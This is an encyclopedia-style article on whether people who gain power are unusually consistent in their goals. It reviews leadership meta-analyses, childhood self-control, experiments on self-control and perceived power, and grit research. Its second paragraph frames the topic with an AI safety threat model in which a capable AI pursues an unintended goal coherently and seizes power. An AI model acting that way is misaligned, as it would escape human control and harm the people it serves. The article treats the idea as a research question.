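# Goal consistency and the acquisition of power in human psychology

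## What goal consistency and power mean

Are people who gain great power unusually consistent in pursuing their goals? This is a question in the psychology of personality and leadership, though historians and economists have also gathered evidence on it. Some biographers describe a future ruler who chose an aim in youth and put it above everything else for decades, while others describe an opportunist who wanted different things at different times and took what came. Both have surely existed, but it is less clear whether either is more common among the powerful than among everyone else. The answer depends a good deal on what "power" and "consistent" mean.

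Some AI safety researchers fear that a very capable AI system could end up with a goal its makers did not intend, and could seize power as a step towards it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that this scenario also assumes the system would pursue the wrong goal coherently over a long period. Coherence here is the degree to which an agent's behaviour serves one stable set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of that paper, had earlier named the assumption "supercoherence" and offered humans as a reason to doubt it, since they are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet and yet undermine themselves and change their objectives. But humans have also seized power over one another throughout history, so it matters how coherent the people who succeeded were.

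### Power, status, dominance and leadership

*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) lists 23 definitions of power from the research literature. The earliest, by the sociologist Max Weber, defines power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance" (quoted in Guinote, 2017, *How Power Affects People*). Many psychologists now define power in terms of control instead. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) defines it as asymmetric control over valued resources in a social relation. One side can give or withhold something that the other side wants or fears, and the other side cannot easily go elsewhere. For example, a manager who picks the staff for a prestigious project has power, in that respect, only over the employees who want to join it.

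For studying goal consistency, the most useful definition of power is control over outcomes that other people value, and therefore the ability to influence them despite resistance. An observer can establish who controls an army without knowing whether that person wants the same things this year as last. If power simply meant getting one's way, a commander with steady aims would count as more powerful than one with the same army but no settled aims. The definition would then assume part of the answer to how consistency relates to power.

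Sturm and Antonakis object that control over resources is too narrow a definition of power. A police officer who walks into a bar changes how people behave there without handing out or withholding anything, and a man who feels bound by a promise is to some extent in the power of the person who holds him to it. They instead define power as having the "discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Among dictators, presidents and billionaires, the two definitions cover nearly the same people, so the dispute doesn't need to be settled here.

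Status is the respect and deference that others grant. Magee and Galinsky describe it as existing in the eyes of other people, whereas power rests on resources that the holder has. A retired scientist whom colleagues revere but who controls no budget has status without power, while a hated landlord has only power. Each can lead to the other, because people entrust resources to those they respect and sometimes respect those who hold resources. In *Power, status, and hierarchy*, van Kleef and Cheng (2020) note that the two tend to occur together in real life and that studies disagree on whether their psychological effects differ.

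Dominance is assertive behaviour aimed at gaining power over others, or a lasting tendency to behave this way. Many people who try to gain power like this fail. The main alternative is prestige, where people defer to someone's skill or knowledge without any need for threats. Leadership is the process of influencing followers towards a goal. A neighbour who organises a street clean-up is leading, even though they can't reward or punish anyone.

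Direct measures of control are scarce, so researchers use substitutes such as job rank, political office, income and wealth. Job rank is easy to record, but a subordinate whose technical knowledge the boss depends on can hold more power than the organisation chart suggests. Political office has a similar weakness, since a ceremonial president outranks the party boss who chose the cabinet. Income reflects scarce skills as well as control, so a surgeon may earn more than a general with thousands of soldiers. Wealth gives its owner the means to influence people, but an heir may never use it, and a list of large fortunes omits a minister who directs a national budget but lives on a salary.

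Influence in a small group is even further from power in the full sense. *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) describes research in a fraternity, a sorority and a university residence hall. Members rated one another's influence, prominence and respect, and the researchers treated high ratings as a sign of power. But respect is a form of status, and a popular fraternity brother controls very little that anyone else needs. Most of these measures also compare people within the ordinary range of power. A middle manager has more power than a clerk, but that difference is small compared with the gap between either of them and a head of government.

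### Five senses of goal consistency

Guinote defines a goal as a mental representation of an end state that a person wants and tries to reach. People can be consistent about goals in at least five ways, which they don't distinguish in ordinary speech.

The simplest kind of goal consistency is keeping the same goals over years. A girl who wants to be a vet at twelve and still wants to be one at twenty-two has stable goals, whether or not she has acted on them.

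Persisting through obstacles is a matter of effort. Someone who fails a driving test three times and books a fourth is persistent, even if the wish to drive is only six months old. (Grit, a trait that psychologists measure with a short questionnaire, combines persistence with stable interests.)

Goal consistency can also mean acting on a goal despite temptation, as when a dieter walks past a bakery. Psychologists usually call this self-control, which *Motives and Goals* (Fishbach and Touré-Tillery) describes as protecting long-term goals from momentary temptations. It differs from persistence because the obstacle is the person's own desire, such as wanting a pastry, rather than an external setback, such as failing a driving test. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) found that people high in self-control also had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals in the first place,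 and that they indulged selectively. Whether they plan it that way is still an open question. Either way, a dieter who eats cake on Saturdays may be quite consistent, though someone who saw them only on a Saturday would think otherwise.

A person's goals may also fit together or conflict. A mother who wants a promotion and wants to be home by four has two goals that compete for the same hours. A man who wants to be frank with everyone and liked by everyone has goals that would conflict even if he had more time. *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988) describes one way to measure such conflict. In the study, 88 undergraduates each listed 15 things they were striving for and rated how much conflict they felt between them. Because the students rated their own goals, the scores don't include conflicts they had never noticed.

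In the last sense, a person is consistent if their choices don't contradict one another. Suppose a tenant prefers a flat by the park to one by the station, the one by the station to one by the river, and the one by the river to the one by the park. No ranking of the three flats fits all of those choices. Economists care about this sense more than most psychologists do. It doesn't require long-term goals, since a shopper could choose groceries with perfect consistency without planning past that day.

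A person can be high on some of these and low on others. Ruth, an imagined city councillor, decided at nineteen that she would be mayor and still wants to be at fifty, so her goal is stable. She is also persistent, as she has lost two elections and is preparing for a third. But she skips fundraising calls to go sailing, so her self-control is poor, and her goals conflict, because she sincerely wants both to cut local taxes and to build an expensive tram line. Ruth would rank among the most consistent people in the city in a study of political ambition that measured only persistence, and near the bottom in one that measured self-control. Neither study would be wrong, but a finding about one sense of consistency can't be treated as a finding about another.

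### Fixed ends and changing means

Suppose Ruth has also switched parties twice, and has campaigned first against a new stadium and later for it. Her tactics would look erratic, but her goal of becoming mayor has not changed. Keeping the same goal is different from keeping the same tactics, and people often do one without the other, because a tactic that brought Ruth closer to the mayor's office ten years ago may now take her further from it. A rival who had stuck to one party and one slogan throughout might just be worse at pursuing the same goal.

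Psychologists often arrange goals in a hierarchy, with broad "superordinate" goals such as staying healthy above concrete "subordinate" ones such as running on Tuesdays. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*, a theoretical review, argues that people do best over the long run when they attend to both levels, partly because keeping the broad goal in mind makes them more flexible. For example, a runner with a bad knee can take up swimming, which changes the subordinate goal but helps preserve the superordinate one.

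The hierarchy also makes it difficult to judge another person's consistency, because every life looks consistent if the end is vague enough. A man who has been a monk, a soldier and an arms dealer can say that he was always looking for fulfilment. Saying that someone held an end fixed is informative only if some things that person might have done would have counted against it. Biographers are especially likely to make claims that fail this test, because they know how the life turned out and can choose an end that fits.

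Power complicates the idea of goal consistency because it is useful for many different ends. A politician may seek office steadily for thirty years while the purpose of holding it changes from land reform to avoiding prison. That politician has pursued power consistently, even though nearly all of their other goals have changed.

### Traits, correlations and standardised differences

Much of the evidence about powerful people comes from personality ratings, which psychologists commonly organise by the Big Five, a standard model that describes personality using five traits. People have each trait to a greater or lesser degree. Extraversion covers sociability, energy and assertiveness. Agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation. Conscientious people are organised, dutiful, self-disciplined and achievement-oriented. Emotional stability is a tendency to stay calm, and researchers often score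 its opposite, neuroticism. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas.

Conscientiousness is the personality trait closest to goal consistency, but it overlaps mainly with persistence and self-control. A conscientious person can work very diligently at each job and still change careers every five years.

Researchers mostly use two numbers to express how strongly a trait is associated with power. The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups.

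Suppose that 100 managers average 54 points on a test of conscientiousness, that 100 other employees average 50, and that the standard deviation within each group is 10. Then

d = (54 − 50) / 10 = 0.4.

With two groups of equal size, a simple formula converts d into r:

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.4 / √4.16 ≈ 0.2.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, explain how to turn such a correlation into head counts by multiplying r by 100, halving the result, and adding 50. This gives 60 here, so about 60 of the 100 managers would score in the upper half of all 200 people, compared with about 40 of the 100 other employees. The rule is exact when both variables are yes-or-no. For bell-shaped test scores like these, the split would be nearer 58 to 42. The managers are more conscientious on average, but about 40 of them would still score in the lower half.

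Whether a correlation of 0.2 is large depends on what it is compared with. Funder and Ozer cite correlations of about 0.14 for the effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain, 0.26 for the tendency of men to weigh more than women, and 0.44 for the link between height and weight among American adults. They would call 0.1 small, 0.2 medium and 0.3 large, and they suspect that most psychological findings of 0.4 or more are overestimates.

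Many writers square the correlation, which gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. For r = 0.2, that share is only 4 per cent. Funder and Ozer think this is misleading, and they borrow a coin game to show why. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's result correlates 0.45 with the total payoff and the dime's correlates 0.89, about twice as much, which matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 per cent, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much. A correlation of 0.2 is a poor guide to any single person, but its effects can add up considerably over many cases.

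### Three separate questions

Suppose a survey found that chief executives scored higher on persistence than their employees, with a d of 0.4. Persistent people might have won more promotions. Promotion might also have made people more persistent, since executives have assistants to clear obstacles. Or a third factor, such as a confident upbringing, might have produced both. The survey alone would not show which of these had happened. Sturm and Antonakis make the same point about corruption. If corrupt people are more eager for power, then finding corruption among the powerful does not prove that power corrupts.

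To test whether goal consistency brings power, researchers need to measure people's consistency before they have any power and then track who gains it. They also have to account for other ways in which consistent people may differ from the rest, such as intelligence or family money.

Experiments can test whether power brings consistency, because researchers can decide who receives power. In one experiment that Guinote describes, participants assessed applicants for an internship. Some learned that their judgement would carry 30 per cent of the weight in the final decision, others that it would carry none. This design can separate the effects of power from the kind of person who seeks it. However, a 30 per cent say over an internship is very little power, and it lasts only an afternoon.

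Finding out what the most powerful people are like requires describing particular people, and the answers to the other two questions do not settle it. Consistency might help a clerk become a manager but not help a minister become prime minister, which could depend on timing and other people's mistakes. Power might also make people more consistent once they have it, in which case the people at the top would be consistent, but an ambitious clerk would gain nothing by imitating them. Even if nearly every ruler is persistent, persistence might be almost useless for predicting who will rule, because millions of persistent people never do.

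## Do conscientious people gain more power?

Conscientious people are somewhat more likely to become leaders, and they tend to earn slightly more. But extraverted people do about as well, and dominant people may do better. Most of the evidence concerns leadership in small groups, job performance and income, which only partly reflect control over outcomes that other people value. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from goal consistency, since conscientiousness includes many other traits.

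### Becoming a leader and leading well

The best-known evidence comes from *Personality and Leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It combined 222 correlations between Big Five traits and leadership from 73 samples, and separated leader emergence (being seen or chosen as a leader) from leader effectiveness (leading well).

| Trait | Leadership overall | Leader emergence | Leader effectiveness |
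|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Emotional stability | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Conscientiousness and extraversion predicted equally well who emerged as a leader, but conscientiousness was the weakest of the Big Five traits at predicting who led well. Emergence matters more for power, because managers who lead badly still control budgets. If half the people in a sample were leaders, a correlation of 0.33 would mean that about 64 of every 100 leaders, and about 36 of every 100 non-leaders, were in the upper half for conscientiousness.

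These figures are higher than the correlations that researchers actually observed, because Judge and colleagues corrected them for measurement error. Questionnaires are noisy, and so are ratings of leadership, and noise in either one makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The usual correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the leadership measure),

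where a reliability of 1 would mean a measure with no noise at all. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.20 and the two reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.65. The corrected correlation is then 0.20 / √0.52, or about 0.28. That is a reasonable estimate of how closely the underlying trait goes with leadership, but a company that used a real questionnaire to pick out its future managers would have to make do with something nearer 0.20.

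The correlation between conscientiousness and leadership also varied widely by setting. It was about 0.36 in student samples, 0.17 in government and military samples, and only 0.05 in business samples, where extraversion still correlated 0.25 with leadership. Perhaps students working on a group project can easily see who is doing the work, whereas large firms promote people for many other reasons. Firms also tend not to hire very unreliable people, so the employees competing for promotion may not differ much in conscientiousness. The weak correlation in business should lower confidence that diligence alone gets people promoted.

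*Great man or great myth*, a meta-analysis of how 25 individual differences relate to effective leadership, found that the strength of the relation depended on the leader's level in the organisation. So a result about shift supervisors may not apply to chief executives, let alone heads of government.

### Job performance and income

Conscientiousness has a better record of predicting job performance. Wilmot and Ones (2019) pooled 92 meta-analyses on the trait, covering more than 1.1 million people and 175 variables that ranged from leadership to procrastination. The science news site Research2Reality reported that conscientiousness was associated with better results on 98 per cent of those variables. The average correlation was about 0.20. In *Big Five Personality Traits and Performance*, Zell and Lesick (2022) combined 54 meta-analyses with 554,778 participants and found a correlation of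 0.19 with performance in general and 0.20 with job performance, the highest of any Big Five trait. The two reviews probably share many underlying studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

Wilmot and Ones also found that conscientiousness helped less in highly complex occupations than in simple or moderately complex ones. They thought it was most useful for pursuing conventional goals that require persistence. An accountant closing the books each month has such goals, but a party leader deciding whether to break up a coalition usually doesn't, because the rules are unclear and hard work on the wrong plan makes things worse. If the pattern extends to the most powerful positions, conscientiousness may most help people who are still some way below them.

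Journals might also have published the studies that found a link and rejected those that didn't. *Mapping Domains of Life Success* (Wilmot, Wiernik and Ones, 2025) reviewed 111 meta-analyses that relate the Big Five to success in 14 domains of life. Of these, 42 had tested for such publication bias, and all 42 reported that it was absent or negligible. This is only partly reassuring, because the other 69 had not tested for it.

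The association with money is weaker. *Who does well in life?* examined a representative sample of 9,646 American adults and found that more conscientious people had higher incomes and more wealth, even among people with similar cognitive ability, demographic background and other Big Five traits. They were also more satisfied with their lives. The associations were small to medium. Some other traits were more strongly linked to particular outcomes, but conscientiousness was the most consistently beneficial.

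*The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2023) pooled 936 estimates from 65 articles. People who scored higher on conscientiousness, openness and extraversion earned more, and people who scored higher on agreeableness and neuroticism earned less. All of these associations were small, with correlations well below 0.1. One reason is that economists typically compare people who have the same education, and sometimes the same occupation. If a conscientious girl earns more as an adult because she stayed at school and became a pharmacist, comparing her only with other pharmacists leaves out most of the effect of her conscientiousness on her earnings. The estimates are therefore a fair measure of pay differences between people with similar backgrounds, but they probably understate the trait's total effect on income. They are also weak evidence about power,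 because income is a poor measure of it.

### Extraversion, dominance and intelligence

*Extraversion Advantages at Work* (Wilmot, Wanberg and colleagues, 2021) did for extraversion what Wilmot and Ones had done for conscientiousness, using 97 meta-analyses and 165 variables. The effects were favourable for 90 per cent of the variables, with an average correlation of 0.14. Over working life as a whole, it is a bit more useful to be conscientious than to be extraverted. But extraversion predicts leadership slightly better than conscientiousness does, and leadership in business clearly better, so the people put in charge of a job are not quite the same as the people who do it best.

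Guinote says dominance is the trait that best predicts upward mobility. Dominant people speak more than others in a group and interrupt more often. Their assertiveness makes them look competent even when they are no more competent than others, so the group gives them influence. Judge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between dominance and leadership, slightly higher than for extraversion as a whole. Extraverts gain influence in a similar way, by talking a lot and sounding sure of their opinions, but Guinote notes that they don't necessarily seek power.

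The comparison somewhat favors dominance, because psychologists define it partly as a tendency to seek power. Its correlation with rank therefore partly reflects the fact that people who try to get power are more likely to get it. But this also makes dominance relevant to goal consistency. Guinote describes dominant people as having strong agendas, particularly about gaining power, and someone who wants to be in charge of every group they join for forty years has held a goal very consistently. A conscientiousness questionnaire would not capture that consistency if the person was also unreliable in smaller ways, such as being late for meetings.

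Intelligence correlates with leadership about as strongly as conscientiousness does. Guinote cites a 2004 meta-analysis by Judge and two colleagues in which the correlation was 0.27 for intelligence, compared with 0.28 for conscientiousness. She calls the relationship with intelligence weak, but Funder and Ozer would place both correlations closer to large than to medium. Appearing intelligent had a higher correlation with leadership, at 0.60. Some of that gap could arise because people who already see someone as their leader also assume that person is intelligent. But Judge and his colleagues thought groups might give leadership to people who are good at managing a reputation for intelligence.

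The evidence doesn't support a fine ranking of these predictors. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) noted that earlier meta-analyses had seldom compared leaders' traits side by side, and that many had found effects of similar size. Traits also overlap. A confident talker tends to be both dominant and extraverted, so the two correlations partly reflect the same people and can't simply be added. Guinote adds that emerging as a leader often takes a combination of traits, such as intelligence and extraversion, which separate correlations cannot show.

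### Which parts of conscientiousness matter

Personality psychologists divide conscientiousness into narrower facets. People high in achievement striving set high standards and work hard to meet them. Self-disciplined people start tasks and finish them even when they are bored. Order is a liking for tidiness and method, and dutifulness is a strong sense of obligation to keep promises and follow rules.

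Judge and colleagues tested two groupings of these facets. Achievement correlated 0.35 with leadership, and dependability, which includes being orderly, dutiful and self-controlled, correlated 0.30. The difference is small and the samples were not all the same, so it only slightly supports the idea that ambition accounts for more of the association than reliability does. *Great man or great myth* also found that leaders with more achievement motivation were more effective. Neither analysis isolated self-discipline, the facet that most resembles goal consistency.

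Self-discipline is close to two senses of consistency, persisting through obstacles and acting on a goal despite temptation. Achievement striving is harder to classify, because a person might work hard but change goals every year. Ruth, the imagined councillor who has wanted to be mayor since she was nineteen, would score high on achievement striving, but so would a rival who had worked hard at property development, then local radio, then politics.

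Order has little to do with consistent goals, since people can keep tidy files on a project they are about to drop. Dutifulness might even work against the pursuit of power. A dutiful official reliably serves goals that are often the employer's, and scruples about rules could keep the official from using some tactics that rivals would use.

No facet of conscientiousness measures whether people keep the same goals over many years, though the grit questionnaire comes closer with its scale for consistency of interest. Evidence that conscientious people become leaders is therefore mostly about effort, reliability and self-control, and it doesn't settle whether lasting goals help people gain power.

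### Self-control in childhood

*A Gradient of Childhood Self-Control Predicts Health, Wealth, and Public Safety* (Moffitt et al., 2011) tested whether children's self-control predicts how well they do as adults. It used a study that has followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, trained observers and eventually the children themselves reported on each child's self-control between the ages of 3 and 11, including problems like acting without thinking, giving up easily and being unable to wait for a turn. The researchers combined these reports into one score and compared it with the participants' lives at 32, when 96 per cent of those still alive took part.

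The children with less self-control had, on average, worse health, less money and more criminal convictions as adults. Among the fifth of children with the least self-control, 32 per cent had an annual income below 20,000 New Zealand dollars at age 32, compared with 10 per cent of the fifth with the most. The figures for criminal convictions were 43 and 13 per cent. Outcomes improved step by step across the whole range of self-control, so the result did not depend on a small group of very impulsive children. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for intelligence and family social class.

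Such adjustments can miss many differences between families, so the researchers also examined 509 pairs of non-identical twins in Britain. The twin with poorer self-control at age 5 was more likely to be smoking, doing badly at school and behaving antisocially at 12, even though both twins had the same parents and home. This makes it harder to attribute these outcomes entirely to upbringing, although non-identical twins still differ genetically and in their experiences outside the home.

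The Dunedin study is good evidence that self-control in childhood helps people do well. But its outcomes are income, occupational standing, savings, health and staying out of trouble with the law, none of which is power over other people. The largest differences are also between people who are poor and people who aren't. Impulsive children are more likely to end up in debt, but that doesn't tell us whether, among people who are doing fine, the most self-controlled go on to gain power.

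### Does promotion make people more conscientious?

Nearly all research on leaders' personalities is correlational. Amari argues in *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?* that such correlations should not be called "effects" because they do not capture cause and effect. The research on leaders' individual differences in his review covered 640,388 people, about 35 times as many as the laboratory and field experiments did.

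Promotion could change a person's personality. A new manager has more deadlines and more people waiting for answers, and may become better organised to cope. Organisational psychologists tested this in two longitudinal studies, measuring personality three times in each. They matched employees who became leaders with similar employees who did not, and compared how the two groups changed. The new leaders became slightly more conscientious, apparently because their jobs demanded more of them. The psychologists had also expected them to become more emotionally stable, but found no clear sign of it.

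In *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations Between Personality and Becoming a Leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2022) compared 2,683 leaders with 33,663 non-leaders in a long-running survey of German households. In the years before they took the post, future leaders were more conscientious than non-leaders, as well as more extraverted, open, emotionally stable and willing to take risks. After becoming leaders, they grew less conscientious and less extraverted.

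The two sets of results differ on how promotion affects conscientiousness. This may be because they involved different jobs, or because the researchers kept measuring for different lengths of time after the promotion. A new manager might be very careful for the first year and then relax. In either case the change appears to be small, and the German results suggest that at least part of the difference between leaders and others exists before the leaders get the job. One would expect this if conscientiousness helped people gain positions of authority, but also if, say, a good education made people both more conscientious and more promotable.

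None of this concerns what a feeling of power does to someone's behaviour in the short run, which psychologists have studied in separate experiments.

### How keeping to a goal impresses other people

Self-control presumably helps people gain power by making them better at their work. It could also help because power often comes from other people, who vote for someone, promote them or defer to them, and who may prefer a person who appears self-controlled.

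Conscientious people might gain less power rather than more, because observers tend to see people as powerful when they ignore constraints, for example by arriving late and putting their feet on the table. Someone who announces a diet and then orders cheesecake might seem powerful for the same reason. In *Self-Control Signals and Affords Power*, Wu, Smallman and Smith (2024) tested the two possibilities against each other in seven experiments. They treated self-control as acting in line with one's important goals, so their research bears directly on goal consistency.

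In the first experiment, 201 Americans believed they were about to do a group task online under an elected leader. They read short profiles of two candidates, each with a New Year's resolution and a remark on how it was going. One candidate was "keeping up pretty well so far" and the other had not kept to the resolution very well. Each participant divided ten votes between the candidates, giving an average of 5.6 to the one who was keeping the resolution and 4.4 to the other. Participants also rated the candidate who was keeping the resolution as more powerful, on a scale that combined how powerful, independent, leader-like and influential the person seemed. The preference was modest, though the resolutions had nothing to do with the task.

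The effect was larger when people judged someone they knew. Wu and colleagues asked 224 workers to describe an incident in which a colleague had shown either high or low self-control. Those who recalled high self-control were more willing to see the colleague in a powerful position, averaging 5.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.43 among those who recalled low self-control (a standardised difference of 0.76).

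A follow-up with 448 people added a third group, who described an ordinary day in the colleague's working life. Their ratings fell between the other two groups' but did not differ reliably from either. So it's hard to say whether keeping to one's goals earns power or lapses lose it. The researchers suspect that people assume others have decent self-control. If so, a story about a lapse would tell listeners more than a story about willpower, which would only confirm what they already believed.

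Two further experiments, with about 400 participants each, tested whether the speed of a decision mattered. In one, a colleague called Sarah describes her diet and exercise routine and later either takes dessert at a company event or goes without. Participants were more willing to give her power when she went without. It made no difference whether she seemed to think about it first, which counts against the idea that observers reward people for acting freely and without hesitation.

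Participants in all of these experiments may have been rewarding virtue rather than consistency, because many people approve of skipping dessert and keeping resolutions anyway. The sixth experiment, which was preregistered and had 802 participants, addressed this by varying the goal and the action separately. A new colleague, Simon, wants either to lose weight or to save money. He then goes either to an expensive restaurant that serves healthy food or to a cheap pizza place, so each choice suits one goal and defeats the other.

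| Simon's choice | Power given when he wants to lose weight | Power given when he wants to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, expensive restaurant | 4.49 | 3.89 |
| Cheap pizza | 3.66 | 4.16 |

The numbers are averages on a seven-point scale, which this time focused more strictly on control over resources. Participants gave Simon higher power ratings for eating pizza when he was saving money than when he was on a diet. For the healthy restaurant, they rated him higher when he was on a diet. The standardised differences were 0.50 and 0.55. Participants also favoured the healthy restaurant somewhat regardless of his goal, so approval of the meal did play a part. But approval cannot explain why the same meal raised his rating with one goal and lowered it with the other. Of the seven experiments, this one most clearly isolates the fit between goals and actions.

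In the last experiment, pairs of students got to know each other by text chat, and one member of each pair secretly followed a script. When asked about a New Year's resolution, that student always claimed to be reading 100 pages a week, but gave the goal as either 50 or 200. The 319 students on the other side of the chat rated their partner as more powerful if the partner had beaten the lower goal than if the partner had missed the higher one. They also recommended the partner more strongly as leader of an upcoming group task if the goal had been beaten, with an average recommendation of 4.57 compared with 4.30.

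This difference is small (d = 0.24), and chance alone would produce one at least as large about four times in a hundred. The researchers also dropped 60 students whose partners had strayed from the script. Even so, the result fits the earlier experiments. This is an odd way for a group to choose its leader, since both partners read the same number of pages and the one who aimed for 200 arguably had the better goal.

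The seven experiments had 2,797 participants in total. *How having self-control leads to power* (Riggle, 2024), a press release, gives the figure as about 3,500, which includes a supplementary experiment. When Wu and colleagues pooled the data, they found that observers judged people who stuck to their goals to be more assertive and competent, therefore saw them as more powerful, and were then more willing to give them power. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this chain is correlational, because they did not vary how competent or assertive people seemed. The chain does offer a way to reconcile these results with the feet-on-the-table finding, since someone who breaks other people's rules seems to be following their own will, while someone who breaks their own diet seems unable to.

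Participants in these experiments handed over little real power. Most of them only rated an imaginary colleague, and even the votes in the first experiment were for the leader of a task that never took place. Participants also judged people of roughly their own standing, whereas real promotions usually come from superiors. The experiments captured a single impression, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly show whether self-control leads to power over the long term. They cite a year-long study of fraternities and sororities that points the other way. Members whom others rated as warm and considerate gained power, but ratings of agency, which covers assertiveness and competence, did not predict who gained or lost it. Being seen as someone who gets things done may help more with new acquaintances than with people who have lived together for a year.

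Observers in all of these experiments rewarded consistency that they saw only in a line in a profile or a remark in a chat. Someone who keeps quiet about an abandoned plan would look as consistent to them as someone who never abandoned one. Wu and colleagues advise people who want power to be careful about announcing ambitious goals they may not reach, although they add that a public goal can also motivate a person to achieve it. A politician could go further and promise only what is already about to happen. If voters and boards choose leaders partly for apparent consistency, as they seem to do with intelligence, those leaders may be better than average at appearing to stick to their goals without being much better at doing it.

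## Grit: staying with a goal versus working hard at it

*Grit* (Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues, 2007) defines grit as a personality trait that combines perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Half of its questionnaire measures perseverance of effort, or working hard despite setbacks. The other half measures consistency of interest, or rarely changing one's goals and interests, and is the most direct scale psychology has of whether people keep the same goals over time. Consistency of interest predicts success poorly, while perseverance of effort predicts it better, though still modestly. Research on grit therefore gives little reason to think that people get ahead by keeping one goal. It may also be a poor test of that idea, because the questionnaire has several faults and researchers have mostly used it to study students.

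### What the questionnaire asks

*Grit* introduced a questionnaire of 12 statements, which *Possible requirement of executive functions for high performance in soccer* lists in full. People rate each statement from 1 ("not like me at all") to 5 ("very much like me"). Six are about effort and describe someone who finishes what they start, works hard, isn't put off by setbacks and has reached a goal that took years.

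The six statements about interests all describe failings, such as setting a goal but often switching to another, taking up new pursuits every few months, or being obsessed with an idea for a short time and then dropping it. Agreeing with these statements lowers the score.

The grit score is the average of all 12 answers, so very different people can get the same score. A journalist who works very hard on a new subject every few months might score 5 on effort and 2 on interest. A stamp collector who has spent forty years on the same albums, without working hard at them, might score 2 on effort and 5 on interest. Both would have a grit score of 3.5. In *What Shall We Do About Grit*, a critical review, Credé (2018) sees no reason to combine the two halves into a single trait.

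### West Point and the early claims

The best-known evidence for grit comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, where new cadets go through a hard summer of training. Duckworth and colleagues gave the grit questionnaire to two classes, of 1,218 and 1,308 cadets, and found that grittier cadets were more likely to stay. Grittier students at an elite university also had higher grades, and grittier competitors in the National Spelling Bee did better. Grit scores improved predictions based on IQ and conscientiousness.

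One later paper reported that cadets with above-average grit were 99 per cent more likely to finish the summer training than cadets with average grit. Marcus Credé, the psychologist who wrote the critical review, told Iowa State University's news service that the true increase was closer to 3 per cent. The larger number is an increase in the odds of finishing, and odds behave strangely when nearly everyone succeeds. Suppose that 95 of every 100 average cadets finish. Their odds are 95 to 5, or 19. Raising the odds by 99 per cent gives about 37.8, and

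37.8 / (37.8 + 1) ≈ 0.97,

so about 97 of every 100 grittier cadets would finish. That is a real difference, but a small one.

Duckworth also told *The New York Times* that grit "beats the pants off I.Q., SAT scores, physical fitness" and many other measures at predicting who will succeed in some situations. In an interview with Aldeman, *Much Ado About Grit*, Credé objected that Duckworth's own data contradicted this. One of the examples came from *The grit effect* (Eskreis-Winkler, Shulman and colleagues, 2014), a study that followed 677 soldiers through a selection course for the Army's special operations forces. Physical fitness explained five times as much of the variation in who got through as grit did, and IQ explained three times as much. These figures compare squared correlations, and squaring exaggerates the differences, as Funder and Ozer's coin game illustrates. The correlations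 themselves would have been about 2.2 and 1.7 times as large as grit's.

The evidence for grit is more favourable at West Point than in the special forces. In *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (2019), Duckworth and different colleagues found that cognitive ability was the best predictor of cadets' academic and military grades, but non-cognitive attributes, including grit, better predicted who finished the initial training and who graduated four years later. In *Putting the Goal Back into Grit*, Tang and colleagues (2020) summarise the same research as showing that grit was the strongest predictor of finishing the training.

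Grit seems to help predict who quits a demanding programme, but this is mainly evidence about persistence. A cadet who gets through the summer has put up with several weeks of misery, which is different from wanting the same thing at forty as at twenty. West Point data that separate the two halves of the grit questionnaire are harder to find, and they show only small differences between the halves. *The relationship between grit, resilience and physical activity*, a systematic review, cites a study of 2,558 cadets in which scores on the academy's physical programme correlated 0.10 with perseverance of effort and 0.06 with consistency of interest.

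### Effort predicts more than steady interests do

Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much ado about grit*, pooled 584 effect sizes from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. They found that perseverance of effort was much more closely related to academic performance than consistency of interest was.

| Scale | Correlation with academic performance | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grit scale | 0.18 | 3% |
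| Perseverance of effort | 0.26 | 7% |
| Consistency of interest | 0.10 | 1% |

These correlations are corrected for measurement error, so the raw ones would be lower. If all the scores followed bell curves, about 58 of every 100 students with above-average grades would also be above average in perseverance of effort. About 53 would be above average in consistency of interest, compared with 50 if grades and the trait were unrelated.

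The correlation between grit and conscientiousness was 0.84, so they shared about 71 per cent of their variation. Many grit items are almost word for word the same as items on conscientiousness questionnaires, and Credé calls grit "a repackaging or relabeling of conscientiousness". That description fits perseverance of effort, which had a correlation of 0.83 with conscientiousness, better than consistency of interest, which had one of 0.61. Consistency of interest is the more original half of the questionnaire, since over 60 per cent of its variation is not shared with conscientiousness. But it is also the weaker predictor, which counts against the idea that lasting goals bring success. Perseverance of effort still helped explain academic performance after Credé, Tynan and Harms took conscientiousness into account.

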